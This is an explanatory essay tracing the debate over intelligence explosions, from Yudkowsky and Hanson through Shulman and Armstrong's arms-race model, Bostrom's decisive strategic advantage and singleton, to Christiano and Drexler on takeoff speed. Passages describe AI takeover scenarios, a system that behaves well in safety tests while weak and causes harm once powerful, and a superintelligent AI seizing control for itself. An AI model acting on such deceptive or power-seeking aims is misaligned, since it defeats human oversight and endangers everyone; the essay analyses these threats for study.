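Yudkowsky thought trade of this kind would be difficult. AI projects in 2008 sometimes shared raw data, but rarely shared what their programs had learned from it. Even two copies of the same program that each learned about apples would store the idea differently, and programs with different designs would have almost nothing in common. Improvements to code would be even harder to share. An AI that could understand and adapt a rival's improvements would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected a hard takeoff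 to have begun by then. He acknowledged that this could change if AI projects became much more alike, but thought people would still fall behind because they could not install the improvements in their own brains.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treated the dispute as one about returns and described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more resources than the last, and progress gradually stops. In "combustion", roughly how he saw Hanson's position, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and no single system matters much. In an "explosion", one system gets large returns quickly and reinvests them.

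Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection, which has no foresight, apparently did not run into steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Yudkowsky inferred that researchers who could improve themselves should do far better.

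Hanson had already objected in 2008 that a factor of four was nowhere near enough to establish this. Yudkowsky agreed that most of the difference between humans and chimps probably comes from how their brains work, so brain size is weak evidence of what more hardware alone would achieve. He claimed only that the record rules out theories in which every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. He also noted that the record may be biased, because planets where evolution got stuck have no one to observe it. Like Good's argument about the lizard and the baby, this evidence extends only as far as human intelligence.

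For hardware, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if researchers ran on the chips they were designing. Suppose computing speed doubles every eighteen months with human researchers. Once the researchers run twice as fast, the next doubling takes nine months, then four and a half, and speed becomes infinite after three years. He did not believe the exact numbers, but he thought progress should at least become much faster. The calculation counts only thinking time and leaves out experiments and factories.

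The evidence from chess is mixed. If a program stays the same, exponential increases in computing power raise its rating only linearly, which looks like diminishing returns. But the programs improved as well. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. This is good evidence that better software can make up for weaker hardware, but it isn't evidence of what a chess program could achieve by working on itself, because people wrote the improvements.

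Some of Yudkowsky's evidence weighed against a sudden takeoff. He suspected that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment was producing only constant progress each year. He concluded that no single growth law covered all these cases and that researchers should model the underlying causes.

Hanson wanted to extend past trends, and Yudkowsky objected with an argument from economics. In the 1970s Robert Lucas pointed out that a known relationship between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the Federal Reserve tried to take advantage of it. Yudkowsky thought growth trends would shift in the same way once the researchers were no longer human. He also complained that everyone picks a different trend. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson had used farming and industry, and someone online had used past predictions of a new world, all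 of which had failed.

Yudkowsky conceded that he could make only vague, qualitative predictions. He did not know what an AI would need to be able to do before an explosion could start, or whether progress from there to superintelligence would take years or seconds. The timing matters greatly for the dispute with Hanson, because if it takes years, rivals have time to copy the leader or to interfere.

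### Chalmers's premises

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument as numbered premises, so that critics could say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
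3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers's examples were disasters, a lack of interest, and active prevention. He used "soon after" to mean within decades, a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky had in mind.

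Premise 3 relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis excludes, by assumption, the series of shrinking gains that Good had overlooked. Yudkowsky used evidence from fossils and chess programs to try to determine whether that assumption holds.

Chalmers's argument does not settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because all four of its statements could be true whether one laboratory reached AI++ alone or a hundred reached it in the same month.

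### Laboratories and governments

If Yudkowsky was right, a single laboratory could overtake a whole country, including its own, and a large population and industry would not help the country catch up. Hanson's view implied that a country that fell behind could buy or copy what it lacked, but it could still be dominated by the leaders for a long time. Industry also spread by copying, and the countries that industrialised early still dominated many others for generations.

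Hanson wrote that people who fear one competitor dominating the rest should promote whatever narrows the gap between competitors, including leaks and shared standards. By that reasoning, a government that protects its lead through secrecy widens the gap and makes a local takeoff more likely.

Neither man said much about governments, however. UberTool is a company. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought the explosion might start at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government, but he expected the outcome to depend on the AI's goals, regardless of who built it. He set aside international politics and the possibility of a monitoring regime preventing an explosion.

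The 2008 posts briefly discussed states. Yudkowsky imagined a state running researchers on computer chips just a day before anyone else, and thought even that lead might be enough if advanced nanotechnology already existed. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. Hanson objected to treating new technology as total war. He warned that people who believe their rivals want total victory will conclude that they must never cooperate with them.

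### After large language models

In one of several paths Yudkowsky had described for AI, programmers with only partial insight would use huge amounts of hardware to push a system steadily up to average human ability, while the system itself could not do AI theory. He thought this path less likely than the others and said it would count against him "to some degree" if it happened. It describes fairly well how companies have developed large language models. He has since written that deep learning in the 2010s scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. But he has also warned against assuming that AI must far exceed human ability before an intelligence explosion can start.

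Language models also count against a view that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, that there would be many specialised AIs, each competent in its own field. Yudkowsky admitted that this might be a straw man. He argued that a system able to replace a human at something like biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. A single language model can now write software, translate and work on mathematics, which is closer to what he expected.

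Hanson was closer to right about how much AI projects would share, which matters because Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff relied partly on their having little in common. Most leading models use variants of one design, the transformer, and some developers publish model weights that anyone can download and adapt. The models also get much of their ability from enormous quantities of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on knowledge, although they learn it from text, whereas people entered Cyc's knowledge by hand. In 2023 Hanson still thought a sudden local takeoff unlikely, because it required several assumptions that were each unlikely on their own.

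Yudkowsky also said in 2008 that, if he was right, programmers should not be able to push an AI past the level of a very smart human to slightly superhuman ability and find that it still improves smoothly, with no explosion. Companies now use their models for a growing share of AI research, but people still direct the work, so that part of the debate remains unsettled.

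## Arms-race models and Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Carl Shulman, who had raised the subject of presidents during the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, wrote a paper a year later on how competition between countries would affect AI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) starts from a disagreement about regulation. Some writers wanted governments to slow AI down to leave more time for making it safe. Believers in the Singularity replied, much as Vinge had, that competition would defeat any such attempt, and some of them cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman looked for ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons.

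Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, who later co-authored a mathematical model of the AI race, compared controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. They concluded (Shulman and Armstrong 2011) that states would have more to gain from controlling AI, but would find it harder to agree.

### A race with one prize

Shulman and Armstrong were more concerned about the speed of research than about AI weapons themselves, which they did not expect to upset the balance of power. A country whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a state might start an AI Manhattan Project, gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and then start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind might then be many generations of technology behind, until their own explosions began. They argued that a gap that large is much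 more likely than a gap of one generation to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

This connected step 4 of the recursion argument, the growing lead, to step 5, power over other states. Shulman and Armstrong supported the connection with the dates on which the first five nuclear powers tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, took seven years to follow the United States. If similar gaps separated AI projects and research sped up enough, the leader could secure a monopoly with much less sacrifice than the United States would have needed to keep its own. But they did not estimate how large the speed-up would be, or say what weapons the leader would use to disarm its rivals.

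In most arms races, second place is worth having, since a country with fewer warheads than its rival can still deter an attack. But if the winner of an AI race can disarm everyone else, second place is worth very little. Each state then has a strong reason to hurry, either because it wants that power or because it doesn't trust a rival with it.

Hurrying is more dangerous if the research itself can cause a catastrophe. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely, and a formal report confirmed it in 1946, after the first tests. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that we can learn little from this case about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk to everyone, because nobody had told the leaders at the time that the risk was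 serious.

They thought the risk from AI might be serious, since a system could behave well in safety tests while it was weak and cause great harm once it was powerful. An accident would hurt every country, while most of the benefits would go to the winner, so each state would tend to accept more risk than the world should. For example, giving AI systems more computing power would speed up research but leave people unable to supervise them in detail. The states that were most optimistic or careless about the danger would be most likely to take the lead.

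The same facts give states a reason to agree on limits. An intelligence explosion threatens every state as soon as anyone starts one, because it could end in an accident or in the winner dominating the rest. One more country with nuclear weapons is a more limited threat, because the existing nuclear powers can deter it and protect their allies.

An AI agreement would also be harder to enforce than a nuclear treaty. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large, specialised equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. Other states can punish a country they catch breaking a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out.

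Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might help with enforcement, particularly if they gave some powers a decisive advantage and those powers used it to impose safety rules. Development could then proceed more slowly, but this would come too late to prevent the race for the first such systems.

If rivals can copy most of what the leader learns, as Hanson expected, first place is worth less and states have less reason to race for it. The danger of an accident would remain, and would still be a reason for states to reach an agreement.

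### Trading safety for speed

Two years later Armstrong and Shulman worked with Bostrom, the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on a mathematical model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first AI. The model has four other quantities:

- *c*, a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
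- µ, the importance of capability. When µ is small, the teams are almost equally able, and taking risks decides who wins.
- *s*, the team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e*, enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

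Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing raises its payoff by *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

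Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B 0.6. If neither team knows these capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

If each team knows its own capability but not the other's, the formula becomes *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half the team's capability. A chooses 0.4 and B 0.3. A wins again, but the chance of disaster is now 60%.

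If both teams know both capabilities, A knows it is ahead by only 0.2. B considers A's success as bad as a disaster, so B would take any risk to win, and it could score 0.6 by taking no precautions. To stay ahead, A has to cut its safety to 0.2, so it wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

With an enmity of 0.5, A could keep its safety at 0.4. B would have to lower its own safety below 0.2 to win. B values A's success half as much as its own, so a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to B than a 40% chance of A's. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

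These figures are for one pair of teams. Averaged over all possible pairs, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This is an example of what Bostrom (2009) called an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

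It is less clear whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's. In the second row, full information is more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so a very risky winner is likely only when all the teams are weak. With full information, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are very capable. In the third row, where enmity is lower, full information is safer, because a leader that can see how far ahead it is knows when it can be careful without much risk of losing.

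Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With five teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, it rises to 80% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and to about 83% in the other two cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner of a large field is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.

These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several simplifications, including that all teams have the same enmity towards each other and go straight to the equilibrium instead of adjusting over time. They also excluded enmity above 1, which would describe a government that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory. Teams in the model cannot steal from each other, sabotage each other or sign a treaty. The model also leaves out recursive self-improvement and assumes that the first AI will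 be powerful enough to be worth the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption that a team does not know its own capability. They argued that this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The assumption is less realistic now that companies compare their models on public tests.

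The result about information complicates arms control, because inspectors checking a rival's safety precautions would probably also learn something about its capability, which in the model can make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust and merging projects, and noted that secrecy can hinder trust. Their model leaves out agreements, so it cannot be used to determine which effect would be larger.

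### Effort and resistance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, tried to explain why the first project might win as much as the race model assumes. He began with the speed of takeoff, which he wrote as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. Bostrom called the relation "merely qualitative" because he had not specified how to measure intelligence, effort or recalcitrance.

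Yudkowsky asked whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder. Bostrom's fraction separates that question from how much effort is available, so a fast takeoff could happen even if improvements kept getting harder, as long as effort grew quickly enough.

The effort to improve an AI system comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and the system itself. At first the system contributes little. Bostrom called the point after which it contributes more than everyone else combined the "crossover". From then on, each improvement adds substantially to the effort available for the next. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant and the system does all the work, its intelligence grows exponentially.

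In a faster example, Bostrom supposed that a system under constant outside effort doubles in capability every eighteen months, roughly the historical rate for computing. This implies that recalcitrance halves each time capability doubles. If this continues after the crossover, the next doubling takes seven and a half months and the one after that takes less than five. Within eighteen months of the crossover, the system is a thousand times more capable.

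Bostrom offered this only as an illustration, and the assumption of constant effort is doubtful because the computer industry has needed many more researchers over time. Some of the past progress therefore came from growing effort, which makes that progress weaker evidence that computers become easier to improve as they get better. If recalcitrance falls more slowly than in his example, or rises, the explosion is slower or may not happen.

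Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A project might already have enough computers to run many copies of its new system, or could buy more. There might also be a large store of knowledge the system had not yet used. He imagined an AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but so much faster than any person that it could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

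This second possibility now looks less likely to cause a sudden jump, because language models absorb much of that material long before they match people at everything. Bostrom had allowed for this by saying the jump would come only if the AI had not already read the material or been able to digest it. He also noted that a system that already needed a supercomputer would be expensive to scale up. He thought a takeoff was more likely to last minutes to a few years than decades, but he did not rule out decades.

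### How far behind second place is

To estimate whether the leader would pull away, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the lag between the first project and the second. If takeoff lasts a week and the second project is six months behind, the first will almost certainly finish before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For a takeoff of months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

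For evidence about lags, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union had raced to develop.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
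| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The lag for the fusion bomb does not match the dates beside it. It seems to run to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb, and not to its less advanced device of 1953.)

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. That is a fair summary of the range, but three of the six lags are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so the record is little help in choosing a figure for AI. It also covers only two superpowers, each determined to keep up with the other, and spies and published research often helped the one behind.

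Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a better comparison for AI, because they do not need new factories. Cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency knew two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but academics did not publish them until 1976 and 1978. Secrecy gave the agency a lead of several years, even though anyone with the right idea could have caught up.

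A project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if its lead is shorter than the takeoff. Bostrom imagined two projects, six months apart, that each need a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, which he defined as intelligence far beyond that of all humanity combined. Each project takes nine months to reach the crossover, when the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at month twelve. The follower starts at month six and reaches the crossover at month fifteen. For the three months in between, the leader has strong superintelligence while people still do most of the work of improving the follower's system.

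Bostrom thought this gap would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling its competitors. If nobody interfered, the follower would finish at month eighteen, so the leader would have to act within six months. The example shows that the leader could be far more capable during that time, but it doesn't show whether the leader could take control so quickly.

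Followers can also catch up by copying the leader. Bostrom compared them to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, and suggested that a follower might lose this benefit if it fell too far behind to understand or use the leader's advances. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. An AI system would have no disgruntled employees to sell its secrets, but the people running the project still could.

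Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that most of the leader's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In Bostrom's year-long example, that could apply to the first nine months, so the follower might not stay a full six months behind.

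### From a better machine to control of the world

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed to the same reading group, doubted that a small project could get far enough ahead to dominate. Most new technologies spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. A small group with better technology may also do less research than the rest of the world combined. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

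Another member of the group replied that a project would not need to outproduce the whole world, since it might need only to overpower the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company would be to rob everyone else.

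A large state that already produces a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its productivity to match all other countries combined, if their output stayed the same. Christiano's objection is therefore much stronger against a small company acting alone than against a superpower that takes over its leading domestic AI project. Matching the other countries' output would not necessarily let the superpower conquer them, because economic output is not the same as military control.

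An AI that is very good at research might be poor at strategy or persuasion. Bostrom replied that a system skilled enough at improving intelligence could give itself whatever abilities it lacked. He also thought that excellence in a single field might be enough if it produced an overwhelming technology, such as machines that build things atom by atom. The first reply works only if the AI can learn the missing skills quickly, without long practice in the world.

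Grace objected that AI systems could become far more capable than all of humanity without anyone gaining a decisive advantage, because many competing people and organisations might control copies of them. She thought control of new technologies was usually divided in this way.

A state that fell behind might still have nuclear weapons. The leader would have to find and disable nearly all of them to remove that protection, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others "at the press of a button", with no deaths and almost no damage. He described what this ability would make possible, but did not explain how anyone would acquire it. Shulman and Armstrong had argued that a gap of many generations would make disarming a rival more likely, but they did not show that it would be enough.

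This remains one of the main disagreements about step 5. An article in Lawfare argues that nuclear deterrence, not artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broad abilities like a person's), is still the most important element of the race between the United States and China. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also treats it as a matter of debate whether AGI will fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction.

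### Whether governments would notice

Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project in their territory that seemed close to takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project by spying, theft, bribery, kidnapping or war. If it could not, it might destroy the project, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. The deterrence proposal of 2025 based a policy on this possibility.

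Bostrom distinguished between those who build a system and those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. Scientists and engineers designed the bomb, but they answered to the army, which answered to the government and ultimately to American voters. An AI company could likewise do all the technical work and still lose control of the result to its government.

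In 2014 intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. Bostrom thought they would start if respected scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be near. He expected that watching a few leading projects would be fairly easy, but that preventing all AI research would be much harder because a person could do it with only a personal computer. Developers now train the most advanced systems in large data centres, which are easier to find than a programmer with a laptop.

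Governments might still miss the signs if industry lobbied against warnings, scientists united to protect their field, or the subject became associated with hype. Bostrom pointed out how much persuasion the Manhattan Project had needed. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Even after the project reached full scale, Roosevelt remained sceptical that it would work or matter much, as did his successor, Harry Truman.

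A paper on international cooperation from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also predicted that governments would dominate AI development in the long run. It quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thought that governments were "likely to out-resource any private company" once they became serious about superhuman AI. The paper allowed for exceptions, such as a takeoff so unexpected that nobody realised what was coming.

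Bostrom considered whether countries might run a joint project instead. Countries have worked together on the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider, but mainly to share the cost. Where security is at stake, each country may worry that its partners will use what they learn in a secret project of their own. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him because the Americans would not even share milking machines.

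### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thought that during this period, and for some time afterwards, it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. He called the situation "vaguely analogous" to superintelligence. The example is still useful because the United States had a lead in a weapon of enormous power and did not use it to take over the world.

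Bostrom described two ways the United States could have tried to do this. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Some prominent intellectuals favoured threatening or launching a first strike, including John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell, a philosopher who had long been active in anti-war movements. Alternatively, the United States could have offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in exchange for a strong international authority that would prevent any country from building the bomb.

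The American government tried a version of the second approach in 1946, when it had the advantage in nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an agency of the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

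Nobody can be sure that the harder approach would have worked. One member of Grace's reading group argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it quickly built more weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might not have defeated it and could have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. The first member conceded that it was hard to tell.

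If the sceptic was right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, and its restraint is weaker evidence of what a state with one would do. The case would then show that even a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world can be too little for world domination. Either reading counts against the claim that the first country to build a powerful new technology will rule the others.

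### From advantage to singleton

Bostrom treated gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it as separate steps. A project that used its advantage to suppress competitors could create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The singleton might be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or even a set of self-enforcing global rules. Any of these would qualify if it could solve the world's major coordination problems, such as preventing arms races.

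Bostrom gave several reasons why people with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. People and states usually don't gamble everything they have for a chance at much more, so a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding tenfold. People may also follow moral rules against certain actions, whatever the reward. And they may be unsure what would happen afterwards, since even successful revolutions often fail to produce the society their leaders promised.

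Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules.

Bostrom argued that these restraints might not apply to a superintelligent AI acting for itself. It might want unlimited resources, follow no moral rules, understand its situation better and have no factions. This argument holds for a takeover by the AI itself, which much of his book is about. It gives much less reason to think that a government in control of an obedient AI would try to rule the world, because humans would still be making the choice.

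The United States could have tried to conquer the world in the late 1940s only by fighting a nuclear war that would have killed an almost unthinkable number of people. Bostrom argued that a country that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would find the idea far more tempting. He also imagined an AI-designed propaganda campaign that persuaded people in other countries to lay down their arms. He was not sure there would be a convincing moral objection to such a takeover if the leading country meant to benefit everyone, for instance by creating a fair world government.

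The fate of the Baruch Plan suggests that good intentions would not be enough to reassure other countries. They would have to trust the leading country's promises before giving up the means to resist it, and afterward they might have no way to make it change course. Shulman and Armstrong had warned that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could have permanent consequences, including unending totalitarian rule.

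## From a self-editing machine to automated research

Yudkowsky and Bostrom usually wrote about a single AI system that improves itself. In the late 2010s, other writers began to describe many AI systems dividing the work of AI research, as in a laboratory. Some write code, others run experiments or check results, and people do less of the work over time. This process does not require any program to edit itself, and it can start while people still do most of the research.

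This shift made step 1 of the recursion argument, in which AI does AI research, a matter of degree. It also made step 3, the returns to research, easier to study, because laboratories have staff, budgets and a record of past progress. But if the process starts gradually and in many places, it is less obvious that anyone would get far ahead of the others.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

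In the reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano had doubted that a small project could get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he made a broader case for a slow takeoff, which he defined as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

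Christiano thought people disagreed mainly about what would happen before anyone built a very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. Believers in a fast takeoff expected the world to look much as it did in 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The difference matters to governments because they would have years of obvious warning in Christiano's version.

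He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an effect. He therefore expected somebody to build the worse version first. He thought history supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

In a longer essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano made the argument in financial terms. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much, train a less powerful AI that could still transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months.

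Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that powerful systems have slightly worse predecessors, but denied that their effects are only slightly smaller. He argued that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not machines that flew 80% more slowly than their aeroplane. He also argued that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in Go while adding little to existing AI techniques, and that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions.

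Bitcoin is a weaker example than the aeroplane because people choose a currency partly based on what others use, so a small difference in design can decide which one wins. Yudkowsky also conceded that whole industries sometimes make money before they reach their most important technology. He thought an AI industry might sell superhuman translation for six months before the end, but that this would change nothing important.

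Christiano and Yudkowsky both took human evolution seriously as evidence about the speed of AI progress. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but almost none of the effect on the world, which looks like a sudden jump from a small improvement. Christiano thought this was the best argument for a fast takeoff but still a weak one, because chimpanzees were not selected for their ability to do science. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever traits were selected for, the change from chimpanzees to humans took relatively few additional genes. He concluded that, for some possible mind designs, a small change brings a very wide range of new abilities.

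Yudkowsky's point shows that such a change exists, but not that AI developers will reach it before they build other systems useful enough to transform the economy. He also admitted that machine learning might follow a smoother path than evolution did.

On recursive self-improvement, Christiano replied that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement". Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, makes a huge difference. He agreed that a mediocre stage would come first, but thought it might last a month or an hour. As support, he pointed out that humans took only about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, a very short time by the standards of evolution.

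Those 10,000 years were also a long time for the people who did the work. How long the mediocre stage lasts depends on how long each round of improvement takes, and the early rounds involve human researchers, chip purchases and long training runs. A feedback loop can cross the threshold and still take years to have a dramatic effect, as the figures below show.

Yudkowsky's objection to measuring takeoff by economic output has held up better. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would hold back less powerful AI. He pointed out that if an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients do not get it any sooner. A state could likewise gain a dangerous military lead from AI without it showing up in the growth figures.

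Events since 2018 have partly supported each of them. Companies were selling language models that write software and translate long before any model could run AI research alone, much as Christiano's argument implies. World output, however, is nowhere near doubling in four years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

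### Drexler's laboratory of services

Christiano wrote mainly about how fast AI would improve. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose ideas about confining superhuman machines Vinge had discussed in 1993, focused more on what would be improving. In a report that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in January 2019, he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing range of services, such as translation or engineering design. One of these services would be developing new ones. He called the end point Comprehensive AI Services.

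Drexler argued that an intelligence explosion could come from automating AI research. People carry out this research as a collection of tasks, and advances in AI gradually automate or speed up human tasks of every kind. They will therefore speed up AI research too, including the work of automating the tasks that remain. Drexler cited programs from 2017 that already searched for better neural network designs or training methods. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and he expected this to continue for some time.

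In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that AI could speed up its own development without any machine rewriting itself. He described a process in which "an AI technology base is being advanced at AI speed", where the base is the shared stock of algorithms, tools and training methods. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but it does not need to know how to develop AI. Developers can build it with the latest tools, test it, and release a version that does not change afterward. He said a machine able to transform itself would be strictly harder to build than this kind of process, so it would not be the quickest way to an intelligence explosion.

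He did not think the arrangement was safe in itself, because anyone with a full range of AI services could use them to build a dangerous independent agent or to give a malicious group new powers.

Drexler's process spreads the work across many systems, but one company could run them all in its own data centres and keep the results. He thought automated research was compatible with either centralised or decentralised development, and that faster progress could strongly concentrate capabilities. He also accepted that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage. His account therefore replaces the machine in steps 1 and 2 of the recursion argument but leaves step 4 open.

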